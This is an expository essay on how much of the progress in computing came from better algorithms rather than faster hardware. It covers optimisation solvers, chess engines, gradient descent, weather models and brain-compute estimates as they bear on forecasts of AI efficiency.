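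Grötschel (2014), in *Future perspectives of optimization*, also shows a broader estimate by Bixby, in which algorithms made solving linear programs 3,300x faster between 1988 and 2004 and machines made it 1,600x faster. Multiplied together, these give 5.3 million, about an eighth of the famous number. Much of the software gain came from having several methods to choose from, because the fastest one depends on the problem. The original method, the simplex algorithm, moves from corner to corner along the edge of the set of allowed plans, while a family of methods that came into wide use after 1984 cuts through the interior.

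In *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022), Koch, Berthold and colleagues studied a later period and averaged over many problems. They report that hardware became about 20 times faster for this kind of work, while algorithms for linear programs improved by a factor of about nine. This fits with Bixby's remark that linear-programming algorithms had made little progress since 2004. Most of the large gain in these algorithms came in the 1990s.

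### Planning in whole numbers

Many plans only make sense in whole numbers. An airline can't buy 3.5 aircraft, for example. Problems in which some or all variables must be whole numbers are called mixed-integer programs, and they are much harder than linear programs. Solvers usually use branch and bound, which first ignores the whole-number condition and solves the linear program that remains. If the answer is 3.5 aircraft, the solver splits the problem into a branch with at most 3 and a branch with at least 4, and repeats the procedure in each. A whole-number plan can't beat the best fractional plan in the same branch, so the solver can discard any branch whose fractional optimum is worse than a whole-number plan it already has.

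Bixby gives an example in which this search never ends. In a slightly simplified form, the task is to make *x* + *y* as large as possible, where both are whole numbers, negative ones included, and 2*x* + 2*y* can be at most 1. If fractions are allowed, the maximum is 0.5, for instance with *x* = 0.5 and *y* = 0. If the solver then requires *x* to be at most 0, *y* becomes 0.5. If it next requires *y* to be at least 1, *x* becomes −0.5, and so on without limit. The problem can be solved without any search by dividing the constraint by 2, which gives *x* + *y* ≤ 0.5. Since *x* + *y* must be a whole number, it can be at most 0. Bixby found this pattern inside a customer's problem with only 51 variables. The solver had worked on it for 1.4 days and explored 32 million branches without getting any closer to an answer.

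The solver uses a similar argument during the search when it adds cutting planes. Each is a constraint that rules out the current fractional answer but no whole-number plan. On one supply-chain problem, the 1997 version of CPLEX explored 489,870 branches in 58 minutes. The 2007 version added 215 cutting planes, explored 12 branches and found the same optimum in 0.63 seconds. The number of branches doesn't depend on the machine's speed, so most of this gain must have come from the software.

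Ralph Gomory described cutting planes in 1957, but commercial solvers relied on plain branch and bound until 1998. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that the version of CPLEX that introduced cutting planes, along with several supporting features, was almost ten times faster than the one before. That is very close to the tenfold reduction that counts as a large jump. Bixby labels the speedup "Mined Theoretical Backlog" because the developers put decades of published mathematics into a working program. As with the fast Fourier transform, the sudden gain came partly from an old idea.

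Averaging over many problems smooths out such steps. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* charts the speed of commercial solvers on 1,892 mixed-integer problems, with the hardware held fixed. Their speed doubled about every 13 months for 21 years. The paper calls the trend surprisingly consistent and attributes part of the smoothness to the test's mix of easy and hard problems.

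Estimates of the total gain differ widely. Koch and colleagues found an average software gain of about 50x for mixed-integer programs between 2001 and 2020, or a doubling every three and a half years. Bixby, whose 2017 slides carry the name of the solver company Gurobi, estimates a gain of more than 1.3 million times since 1991, or 1.8x a year. Some of the difference arises because Koch's period begins after the jump of 1998. But Bixby also reports a 43x gain for Gurobi's solver in the eight years after 2009, nearly as much as Koch and colleagues found in two decades.

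The measured gain also depends on the method. Bixby multiplies the gains between successive versions, while Koch and colleagues directly compare the solvers at the two ends of the period. In the summary of a talk on the study, *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch (2022) explains that the old programs can't solve, in any reasonable time, many problems that now take seconds, so he thinks the averages considerably understate the progress. If testers stop an old solver at a time limit and record the limit as its time, the solver looks faster than it was.

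Multiplying factors can mislead in the other direction. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) multiplies a software gain of 780,000x since 1991 by a hardware gain of 570,000x to get 450 billion. At that rate, a problem that took one second in 2015 would have taken about 14,000 years in 1991. Nobody can check that figure, and a 14,000-year run was never a real option. Users in 1991 gave their solvers smaller problems, on which the gain since then has often been smaller.

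Bixby also takes up Stiller's question, and says that a modern solver on a 1991 machine would be about 300 times as fast as a 1991 solver on a modern machine. The averages of Koch and colleagues imply a much smaller difference for 2001 to 2020. New software on an old machine would be about 2.5 times as fast as old software on a new machine for mixed-integer programs, but only about half as fast for linear ones.

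Linear-programming software has recently begun to change with the hardware. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a solver for graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do thousands of simple calculations at once. The simplex algorithm moves from one corner to the next and is hard to split into simultaneous calculations, so the new solver uses a method that consists mostly of multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers. This method would have had little appeal on a 1990s processor. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) mentions GPUs as a source of continuing progress and notes that no single technique explains the gains in mixed-integer solvers, which built up over decades.

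### What Deep Blue searched

In 1997, IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. It had 480 custom chess chips and 30 processors running at 120 MHz. A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves by both sides and scores how good each final position looks. If every position allows 30 moves, looking four moves ahead (two by each side) leads to 30⁴, or 810,000, final positions.

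No serious program examines all 810,000 positions. Suppose it has found that one move keeps the game level, and then finds that the opponent's first reply to a second move wins the queen. The second move is already worse than the first, so the program can skip the other replies to it. This trick, called alpha-beta pruning, leads to the same decision as the full search. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it needs to examine only 1,799 positions. Each extra level of search then multiplies the work by about 5.5 (the square root of 30) instead of 30. This is close to an estimate by David Levy and Monty Newborn, cited by Grace, that a program needs to be six times faster to search one level deeper.

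Deep Blue used pruning, so it wasn't strictly brute force, although Sutton counts its victory as a success for massive search. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by Hippke, describes its algorithms as simple by today's standards and attributes its strength to its hardware. Later programs save work mainly by giving up early on moves that look poor, at some risk of missing a good one, and by scoring positions more accurately, so that a shallower search is enough to choose a good move.

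### A modern program on slower and slower machines

Hippke wanted to know how well a modern chess program would have played on older computers. He used Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, and reduced the number of positions it could examine per move. He measured its strength using Elo, the chess rating system. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 64% against them, and a player rated 400 points higher about 91%.

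In his first version of the experiment, Stockfish 8 reached Kasparov's level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. He repeated the experiment more carefully in 2021, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*. He started the program at 17.5 million positions per move and played it against a copy with half the time per move. He then played that copy against one with half its time, and continued until he had halved the compute 12 times.

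| Positions examined per move | Elo rating | Points lost in the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | – |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 17,100 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The first four halvings of compute lowered the program's rating by 97 points in total, and the last four lowered it by 899. Halving compute weakens a strong program only slightly when it has plenty, but much more when it has very little. The program passed Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at roughly 90,000 positions per move, about 200 times fewer than at the highest compute level tested.

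Hippke converted the ladder into a lead in years by estimating when home computers could first examine that many positions. He concluded that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a good home computer of 1997, whereas the programs of the time reached that level on home computers only around 2006. The lead is about ten years, down from around 15 in his first version.

The conversion into years is the least certain part. Hippke says his match between speeds and years could be wrong by a factor of a few for most dates. One of his benchmarks suggests a longer lead. He lists a 1995 Pentium at 6,200 positions per second, so it could search about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds per move used for his top rating, enough for almost 3,000 points. He also ran Stockfish unchanged, although programmers could have adapted it to old machines and gained perhaps another factor of a few.

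### How much progress is adaptation to bigger computers

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano questioned whether such results measure only software progress. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, which he posted in July 2021, divides progress in chess into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software that is better adapted to bigger computers. Programmers write for the machines they have, so a program from 2020 may use ideas that help only when a computer can examine millions of positions per move. A programmer in 1995 would have been right to leave those ideas out.

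Christiano offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate these parts. It needs two matches between an old and a new program, both close to the best of their time:

- The old program runs on the hardware of its own period, and testers find out how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This shows how much the software has improved at the task the old programmers were working on.
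- The new program runs on modern hardware, and testers find out how much compute the old program needs to keep up. This includes the same improvement plus the adaptation to bigger machines.

He imagines that the new program could win with 1% of the old machine's compute, while the old program would need 10,000 times the new machine's compute to reach the modern level of play. The gain would then be 100x at the old level and 10,000x at the modern level. Both figures are correct, because the gain from adaptation depends on scale.

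Hippke's ladder shows one way this can happen. At the top, doubling the compute of Stockfish 8 adds only 14 points. If an old program's gains shrink in the same way but at a lower rating, it needs an enormous amount of compute to reach the modern level. At low ratings both programs gain a lot from each doubling, so a given difference in strength corresponds to a much smaller factor of compute. Hippke noticed that the modern program's advantage shrinks on the slowest machines.

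He then tested whether an old program could keep up with a new one. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes how he began with Rebel 6, a descendant of the 1992 world computer champion, running on a modern computer. It lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish. Losing every game doesn't show how far behind Rebel 6 was, and from the ratings he expected only about one draw in 2,199 games.

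So Hippke chose two programs closer together in time, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times the compute (range 30 to 35) to match Stockfish 13. Good home processors became about 8 times faster over the same eight years. That is five doublings from software and three from hardware. In Elo points, the extra hardware closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on the estimate of the gap used. Hippke attributes the remaining 50% to 70% of the progress to better algorithms.

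Because this test took place at the modern level of play, the factor of 32 includes adaptation. Hippke didn't run the opposite match, in which Stockfish 13 would play Stockfish 3 with less and less compute, so the size of the adaptation is unknown. A reader of Christiano's post thought it was large, because modern programs store positions they have already examined in much bigger tables than old machines could hold. In reply to similar concerns, Hippke noted that table size changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points, but that holds for a modern program on a modern computer. Stockfish has also contained a small neural network since version 12, so part of its advantage in play comes from the compute its developers used beforehand to train that network.

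### How far the chess tests can be trusted

Hippke ran these tests at home with short games, lasting at most 30 seconds each in the match between Stockfish versions. He assumes that the result also holds for longer games but hasn't tested it. It may not, because more time means stronger play, and Christiano argues that the measured gain changes with the level of play. The speed at which programmers test also matters. Stockfish's developers try out most changes in very fast games because they can't play thousands of long ones after every edit, while the most respected competitions allow from 3 to 90 minutes. Hippke suspects that nobody tunes programs for the very small amounts of compute at the low end of his tests.

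Matches between versions of the same program tend to exaggerate the differences. Stockfish's own tests put version 13 at 631 points above version 3, while a rating list that includes many other programs puts the gap at 379. Hippke's ladder also consists of games between copies of one program, so the ratings near the bottom may be too low. The gain from searching more positions may also differ between programs. Houdini 3, from 2013, gained at least 70 points per doubling up to about 4 million positions per move, while Stockfish 8's gain had fallen below 70 points at around 1 million.

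A commenter on Christiano's post objected that chess is a biased choice. The commenter argued that chess has a long record and a consistent measure of strength because its progress was slow and steady, and that a field with one huge breakthrough would have looked different. Christiano answered that he wanted data from many fields, including any with such breakthroughs, and that he knew of very few cases of a breakthrough coming after people had begun to care about the problem. He also thought that machine learning had so far advanced by accumulating little tricks, much as chess programs had.

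### Grace's six domains

The broadest comparison is still Grace's 2013 report, which covers SAT solvers, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning. She collected competition results, rating lists and published records, rather than running old programs on new machines herself, and estimated how much of the progress was due to hardware. She concluded that gains from software were 50 to 100% as large as those from hardware, though the evidence behind this overall figure is very uneven. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for roughly half of that. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades, but the compute used to set the records rose ten-thousandfold, and she couldn't separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute.

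Counting doublings makes later measurements comparable with her range. In the Stockfish test, software gained 32x (five doublings) and hardware gained 8x (three), so the software gain, measured in doublings, was 167% of the hardware gain.

| Comparison | Software gain | Hardware gain | Software doublings as a share of hardware doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning problem, 1988–2003 | 43,500x | about 1,000x | 155% |
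| Linear programs, 1988–2004 | 3,300x | 1,600x | 110% |
| Linear programs, 2001–2020 | 9x | 20x | 73% |
| Mixed-integer programs, 2001–2020 | 50x | 20x | 131% |
| Stockfish, 2013–2021 | 32x | 8x | 167% |

Four of the five are above Grace's range, though none is far from it. The highest values come from a single planning problem, probably picked for its large gain, and from a home experiment with short games. The research project AI Impacts repeats her figure in *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) but gives it only "low confidence" and hasn't re-examined the question in detail.

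Grace's other finding, that progress was mostly smooth from year to year, has held up for chess. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, equalled about four years of ordinary progress. The rating list moved to faster computers at the same time as a new program, Rybka 3, took the lead, so software caused only part of the jump. But Grace points out that ratings also jumped on two other lists that hadn't changed their hardware.

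Progress on individual problems was much less even than these averages. In Marques-Silva's SAT records, one solver often fails to solve a problem within the time limit and the next solves it in seconds or less, after which solving times improve slowly. Different problems make this jump in different years, so an average over hundreds of problems rises steadily.

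## Whether present AI methods are brute force

The record of other fields bears on AI only if AI is brute force in a similar way. People who use the phrase about AI can mean three different things:

- Exhaustive search: the program tries every candidate answer.
- Generality: developers use one general method for everything, although specialised programs would do many of the jobs with less compute.
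- Waste: the method uses more compute or more data than the task requires.

The largest gains in computing came from replacing exhaustive search, so the comparison would be strongest if AI systems searched exhaustively too.

### How gradient descent avoids guessing

A language model in training reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). If the next token is "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.2, the error is −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. At a probability of 0.9, the error is about 0.1. Training adjusts the numbers in the network, called parameters, until the average error is low.

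The method for doing this, gradient descent, is easiest to see with a single parameter. Suppose a program predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by *w*, and *w* is currently 3. For *x* = 2 it predicts 6, but the right answer is 10, so the squared error is 16. Calculus gives the slope of the error at this point as −16. The minus sign means that raising *w* lowers the error, so the program doesn't have to try a lower value of *w* to find out that it is worse. If the program raises *w* by 0.05 times the size of the slope, *w* becomes 3.8, the prediction becomes 7.6 and the squared error falls to 5.76.

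A large model has billions of parameters, and the gradient lists the slope of the error with respect to each one. At each step the training program moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the error.

*Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) studies a blind search method called "guess and check" on small networks. The program fills a network with random numbers, keeps it if it classifies every training example correctly, and otherwise discards it. A function that labels examples at random gets *n* yes-or-no labels right with probability 1/2ⁿ, which for 100 examples is about one chance in 10³⁰. Developers train language models on far more data, trillions of tokens.

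A more sensible way to guess is to make small random changes and keep the ones that help. This also works badly in large networks, because a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to the best one. According to *How to guess a gradient* (2023), the cosine of the angle between them shrinks in proportion to 1/√*N* for a network with *N* parameters. With a billion parameters it is around 1/32,000, so nearly all of the movement is useless.

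The obvious way to compute the gradient is by brute force, changing each parameter slightly in turn and rerunning the network to see how the error changes. This takes a billion runs for a billion parameters. Backpropagation starts from the error and works backwards through the network, reusing each intermediate result for all the parameters that depend on it. According to *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015), computing the full gradient this way typically takes two to three times as much computation as running the network once, and always less than six times as much. This ratio doesn't depend on the number of parameters, which *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) calls the "cheap gradient principle" and traces to work from 1982.

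For a billion parameters, backpropagation therefore takes several hundred million times less computation than changing them one by one. Like the gain from the fast Fourier transform, this gain grows with the size of the problem, and it is even larger. Neural-network training had already shifted from brute force to an efficient algorithm decades before ChatGPT.

Some researchers are now going back towards guessing to save memory, because backpropagation has to store the network's intermediate results or recompute them. Chaubard, Kochenderfer and Ré (2026), in *Probe-Space Preconditioning for Fast and Stable Zero-Order Training*, estimate that training a 30-billion-parameter model in the usual way takes about 600 GB of memory, against 60 GB for a method that only runs the network with random changes. They say such methods have taken longer to reach a good result, and they are trying to close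 that gap. Training a model from scratch this way is harder still. *EA4LLM* (2025) reports falling error in models of up to 32 billion parameters, though with a noisier training signal, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that the method needs many random changes per step.

### Where the charge has more force

The criticism that general methods use far more computation than specialized ones is plainly true of some tasks. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore performs about 200 billion operations to write one digit of a sum that a processor could compute in one. This is why developers let their models call a calculator or write a short program.

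The charge that present AI methods waste compute is mainly about how models run when people use them. A standard model does the same amount of computation for every token. After "once upon a", the next word is almost certain, but the model uses as much computation to predict it as to predict a token in the key step of a proof. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, which reduces the computation, but usually by the same amount for easy and hard tokens. Models that write out their reasoning do use more computation on hard problems, because they write more tokens.

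Attention, the step in which a transformer compares every pair of tokens, looks wasteful in long texts because most pairs have little to do with each other. A text of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs, and a text of 100,000 tokens has about 5 billion. The number of pairs matters less in short texts, because most of the computation there is in other steps, which grow only in proportion to length.

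Repeated sampling comes closest to exhaustive search. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 1% of its attempts, and another program can test whether an attempt works. With 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Reaching 99% takes about 460 attempts. Like brute force, this method generates candidates and tests them, but it tries only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens. A few hundred attempts are enough only because training has made the model far more likely to generate plausible answers.

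None of this proves that the compute is wasted. No method can search an unordered list of a million names better than checking them one by one, even though that looks wasteful. To show that a language model uses more compute than its task requires, someone has to produce a method that uses less or give a good reason to think one exists. The argument's third premise is that such a method exists, so the claim of waste can't serve as separate evidence for it.

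### What the Bitter Lesson does to the comparison

Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* for search and learning over built-in human knowledge, with examples from four fields. The chess researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game complained that "brute force" had beaten Kasparov. Go researchers spent years trying to avoid search by using special features of the game, and made much more progress once they embraced search and learning. Speech recognition went from hand-written knowledge about words and the vocal tract to statistical methods, and then to neural networks that relied even less on human knowledge. In computer vision, learned networks replaced programs that looked for edges and cylinders.

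Sutton's explanation is that the price of computation falls exponentially, but researchers plan their projects as if they will always have the same amount. With a fixed amount of compute, the only way to improve a program is to add human knowledge. This helps at first, but later it limits the program by making it more complicated and less able to use extra compute, while search and learning keep improving as compute gets cheaper.

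On this account, a forecaster in the 1970s who expected clever shortcuts to replace heavy computation in speech recognition would have been wrong for decades.

Nielsen doubts that the examples are so clear. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions per second at its peak, but it judged them using about 8,000 features, many of which came from chess experts. One feature concerned rooks placed behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's developers considered it critically important in a game of the 1997 match. Nielsen sees the machine as a hybrid of search and expert knowledge. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that later taught itself chess from the rules alone, fits Sutton's account, but Nielsen guesses that Deep Blue would have trounced it on 1997 hardware. The claim that general methods win "ultimately" leaves open whether that will take five years or fifty.

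He also objects to the choice of examples. Nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and he says human understanding has contributed far more than faster chips to factoring whole numbers. If "AI" means the problems that hand-designed methods handle badly, then excluding these examples as non-AI problems makes it true by definition that those methods do badly in AI. Sutton's sample has a selection problem, as do the famous success stories on the other side.

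Nielsen quotes Danilo Rezende, a DeepMind researcher, who thinks the lesson applies more where knowledge of the domain is weak or hard to express mathematically. This would explain how both histories can be true. A programmer can write down the repeating weights in a Fourier transform exactly and build them in without losing anything, but nobody has an exact description of what makes a photograph show a cat. The physicist Kyle Cranmer says that some problems in particle physics, where the symmetries are known exactly, are nearly hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become tractable once the symmetries are built in. On this view, shortcuts designed by people should keep outperforming general methods in the parts of AI that have exact mathematical structure, and language probably has less of that structure than physics.

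### Sutton against wasteful learning

*The Bitter Lesson* leaves room for better algorithms, since it objects only to building in what people already know about a domain. It asks researchers to build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover such knowledge, and a meta-method can be efficient or inefficient. Backpropagation, for example, contains no facts about chess or grammar, and it greatly reduces the computation needed for learning. Sutton's argument does imply that a trick that helps small models but stops helping as compute grows will lose its value.

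Richard Sutton's later statements leave little doubt that he cares about efficiency. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he was unsure whether language models are an example of his lesson, because they use massive computation but also absorb huge amounts of human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of a method that relied on human knowledge and was surpassed. He also described the lesson as an observation about one 70-year period that might not hold for the next 70 years.

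In July 2026, Sutton founded a start-up called Oak Lab with Khurram Javed. He called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and in need of "fundamentally new ideas", according to The Next Web's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026). He objects that standard gradient descent corrects an error by adjusting all the parameters, including those that had only responded to noise, so the network learns the noise too. Oak Lab's alternative learns which signals predict something and gives credit only to those. The design he presented at the NeurIPS conference in *The Oak Architecture* learns a separate step size for each parameter.

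Oak Lab says that its methods need orders of magnitude less compute and energy, and it wants to run a trillion-parameter agent on 20 watts. So far the only evidence is the company's own tests, in which the new method found a real pattern that the standard one lost in noise. Sutton said that month that the full design can't be built yet, according to the Chinese news site ScienceNet. Still, he wrote the best-known argument for using more compute, and he now agrees with those who think that present methods waste most of it. His evidence is about learning algorithms, and he doesn't appeal to the history of sorting or chess.

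### When the neural network is the cheap method

In weather forecasting, machine learning has replaced a method that needs much more computation. A conventional forecast divides the atmosphere into millions of cells and uses the laws of physics to calculate how air, heat and moisture move between them. The main model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) uses cells about 9 km across and calculates the weather a few minutes ahead at each step. A ten-day forecast takes nearly 2,000 steps and about an hour on a cluster with 11,664 processor cores.

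Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind presented a learned alternative, GraphCast, in *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the state six hours ahead. It feeds each prediction back in, so a ten-day forecast needs only 40 steps. A forecast takes less than a minute on one of Google's AI chips, and it was more accurate than ECMWF's on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Physical simulation is hardly brute force in the strict sense, since it uses the known equations. GraphCast needs less computation because it learned a shortcut through those equations that no person wrote down.

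GraphCast reduces total compute only once its savings on forecasts exceed the compute used to train it. Training took about four weeks on 32 chips, which is 1.3 million chip-minutes, or the compute of more than a million GraphCast forecasts. One of these chips can perform about as many operations per second as 8,000 of the cluster's cores, so a physical forecast corresponds very roughly to 90 chip-minutes. On these figures, the savings exceed the training compute after about 14,500 forecasts. ECMWF runs about 100 forecasts a day, because it repeats each one from slightly different starting conditions to see how uncertain it is, so it would reach that number in about five months.

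| | Physical simulation | GraphCast |
|---|---|---|
| Compute before the first forecast | none for training | 1.3 million chip-minutes |
| Compute per ten-day forecast | roughly 90 chip-minutes | under 1 chip-minute |
| Total for 1,000 forecasts | 90,000 | 1.3 million |
| Total for 100,000 forecasts | 9 million | 1.4 million |

This is amortisation, and the table shows why it saves computation only when the model is used enough times. The estimate compares the chips' top speeds, which neither program reaches, and leaves out the failed experiments that come before any successful training run. It also leaves out the computation used to produce the training data. GraphCast learned from 39 years of reconstructed weather, which ECMWF produced by combining observations with its physical model. ECMWF also uses that model to work out the starting conditions for each new forecast, so GraphCast still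 depends partly on the physical simulation it would replace.

The two forecasts also differ in detail. GraphCast's grid is about 2.5 times coarser than the physical model's. A physical model on that coarser grid would need around a sixteenth of the compute (2.5 times fewer cells in both horizontal directions and 2.5 times fewer time steps), though it would be less accurate. Networks that minimise average error also tend to blur their long-range forecasts, because a smooth forecast usually has a lower error than one that puts a sharp storm in slightly the wrong place. The efficiency gain is therefore close to a hundredfold for users who want good average scores, but much smaller for those who need fine detail.

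Chess has gone through a similar change. In its published matches, AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, roughly a thousandth of Stockfish's 60 million. But AlphaZero almost certainly used more compute per move, because it ran a large neural network on every position, using four AI chips that could together perform hundreds of trillions of operations per second. Before the matches, it had played training games against itself for nine hours on 5,000 chips.

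The small network that Stockfish's developers added in 2020 is a better example of a saving. It runs on an ordinary processor, and because a move changes only one or a few pieces, the program updates the previous calculation instead of starting again. The developers trained the network on positions that Stockfish had already scored by searching ahead, so it learned to estimate the result of a search without doing one. This moved into training some of the compute that players would have used in every game. The new version looked at fewer positions per second but played much better in the same time.

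The same accounting can't be completed for language models, because no older, slower program could hold the same conversations. We can count only the compute for training and use. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the network and four to compute the gradient, while answering takes two. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore has to process about 30 trillion tokens in use before answering has taken as much compute as training. A popular chatbot can reach that figure. Without an older program, the nearest comparison is with a person, which raises the separate question of how efficiently brains learn.

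### A problem without a specification

Comparisons with other fields also assume that the old and new methods produce the same result. A sorting method must return the same items it was given, in ascending order, and a Fourier transform is defined by a formula. A programmer can use these exact specifications to prove that a faster method is correct.

Intelligence has no specification of this kind. Sutton made a similar point about language models when he told Patel that ordinary conversation has no definition of the right thing to say. Two models with the same test score can differ in abilities the test doesn't measure. If a new model matches an old one on a reasoning test with a tenth of the compute, the developers may have found a better method, or they may have dropped abilities that nobody measured, such as knowledge of rare languages. If a sorting program became faster by dropping some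 of the names, anyone could detect the error by checking the output.

Some AI tasks are closer to sorting because they have clear goals. A chess program either gives checkmate or doesn't, and a proof checker either accepts a proof or rejects it. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science* describes Sutton's view that such goals turn generating text into a process of search and discovery. Comparing efficiency with older programs makes good sense for these tasks. But a proof checker defines only what counts as a proof of one theorem, not the general ability to prove theorems, which developers try to train and forecasters want to predict.

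The missing specification also makes it harder to rule out large gains. The proof that sorting by comparison needs about *n* log *n* steps depends on knowing exactly what the program must do, so nobody can prove a similar limit for "a useful assistant". Developers can also accept a slightly different result that takes far less computation, as GraphCast's developers did when they gave up the finer grid.

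## Whether brains and small models show that far cheaper learning is possible

Nobody can prove how little compute a useful assistant needs, but people are general learners, and researchers have estimated how much computation a brain performs. If people learn with far less compute than language models, a more efficient method exists, whether or not anyone knows how to program it. This comparison is the most direct support for the argument's third premise.

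### Thirty years of computation

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many floating-point operations (FLOP) per second a computer would need to do what a brain does. The method he trusts most counts the electrical pulses that neurons send each other across junctions called synapses. A brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and a pulse crosses each one 0.1 to 1 times per second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ crossings per second. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each crossing, it needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough, and puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ below 10%.

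Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would use about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 30. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026) estimates nearly 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in 2026.

| Brain's FLOP per second | FLOP in 30 years | Grok 4's training used | GPT-6 Astra's training used |
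|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 50,000x as much | 100,000x as much |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 500x as much | 1,000x as much |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 5x as much | 10x as much |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/2,000 as much | 1/1,000 as much |

By Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing speed, a person learns with a thousandth of the compute used to train the largest model. At the top of the range he finds plausible, the difference is only about tenfold, and it disappears if the brain runs at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. The estimates for AI are uncertain too, because companies rarely publish the numbers. For example, Epoch AI had to use a remark about cost to estimate that training Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. That ninefold range is still much narrower than the ten-thousandfold range that is plausible for the brain.

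The size of the gap also depends on when the model was trained. GPT-3, from 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, a tenth of the middle estimate for a person. GPT-3.5 took 2.6 times that estimate, and GPT-4 took 21 times. In 2020, the same calculation would have suggested that language models needed less compute to learn than people do, although GPT-3 couldn't do most of what an adult can. The thousandfold figure therefore depends on the assumption that the person and the model end up with comparable abilities.

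### A lifetime of words

The difference in training data is easier to establish, because it doesn't depend on what happens at a synapse. BabyLM is a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized collections of text. Its organisers estimate that a child has heard at most about 100 million words by age 13. At that rate, a 20-year-old has heard about 150 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has seen 50,000 times as many.

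Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and deep learning, gives a smaller gap in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023). He estimates that people think at about 10 tokens per second, or 10 billion tokens in 30 years. By his count, GPT-3 trained on about 50 times as much and GPT-4 on perhaps 1,000 times as much. His figure for people covers everything a brain could process in words, day and night, rather than the words a person hears. Neither estimate includes what people learn by seeing and handling things, so both may understate how much data people need.

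Learning from less data may not save any compute. At six operations per parameter for each token, a model with 10¹⁴ parameters, one for each synapse in a brain, would need 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to learn from 10 billion tokens. A model with a hundredth of the parameters would need the same compute to learn from a hundred times as many tokens. This trade-off, which Cannell describes, suggests that people can learn from so few words partly because their brains are so large. If so, developers could match the brain's data efficiency by building enormous models, but they wouldn't use any less compute.

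### Why the brain may not be the limit

The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP comes from a forecast of AI progress that Ajeya Cotra drafted in 2020 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that also published Carlsmith's report. She called it the "lifetime anchor" and gave it only 5% of the weight in her forecast. She also multiplied it by about 1,000, partly because human inventions tend to take far more energy to make and run than their natural counterparts. She doubted the anchor in part because several companies could already have afforded such a training run, but none had produced AI that transformed the world.

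In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Byrnes replies that money couldn't help those companies because nobody knew the brain's learning algorithm. He also thinks that the factor of 1,000 counts the same inefficiency twice. He estimates that a computer running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second draws about 200 kilowatts, 10,000 times as much as a brain, so converting neurons to FLOP already includes a large penalty for using chips.

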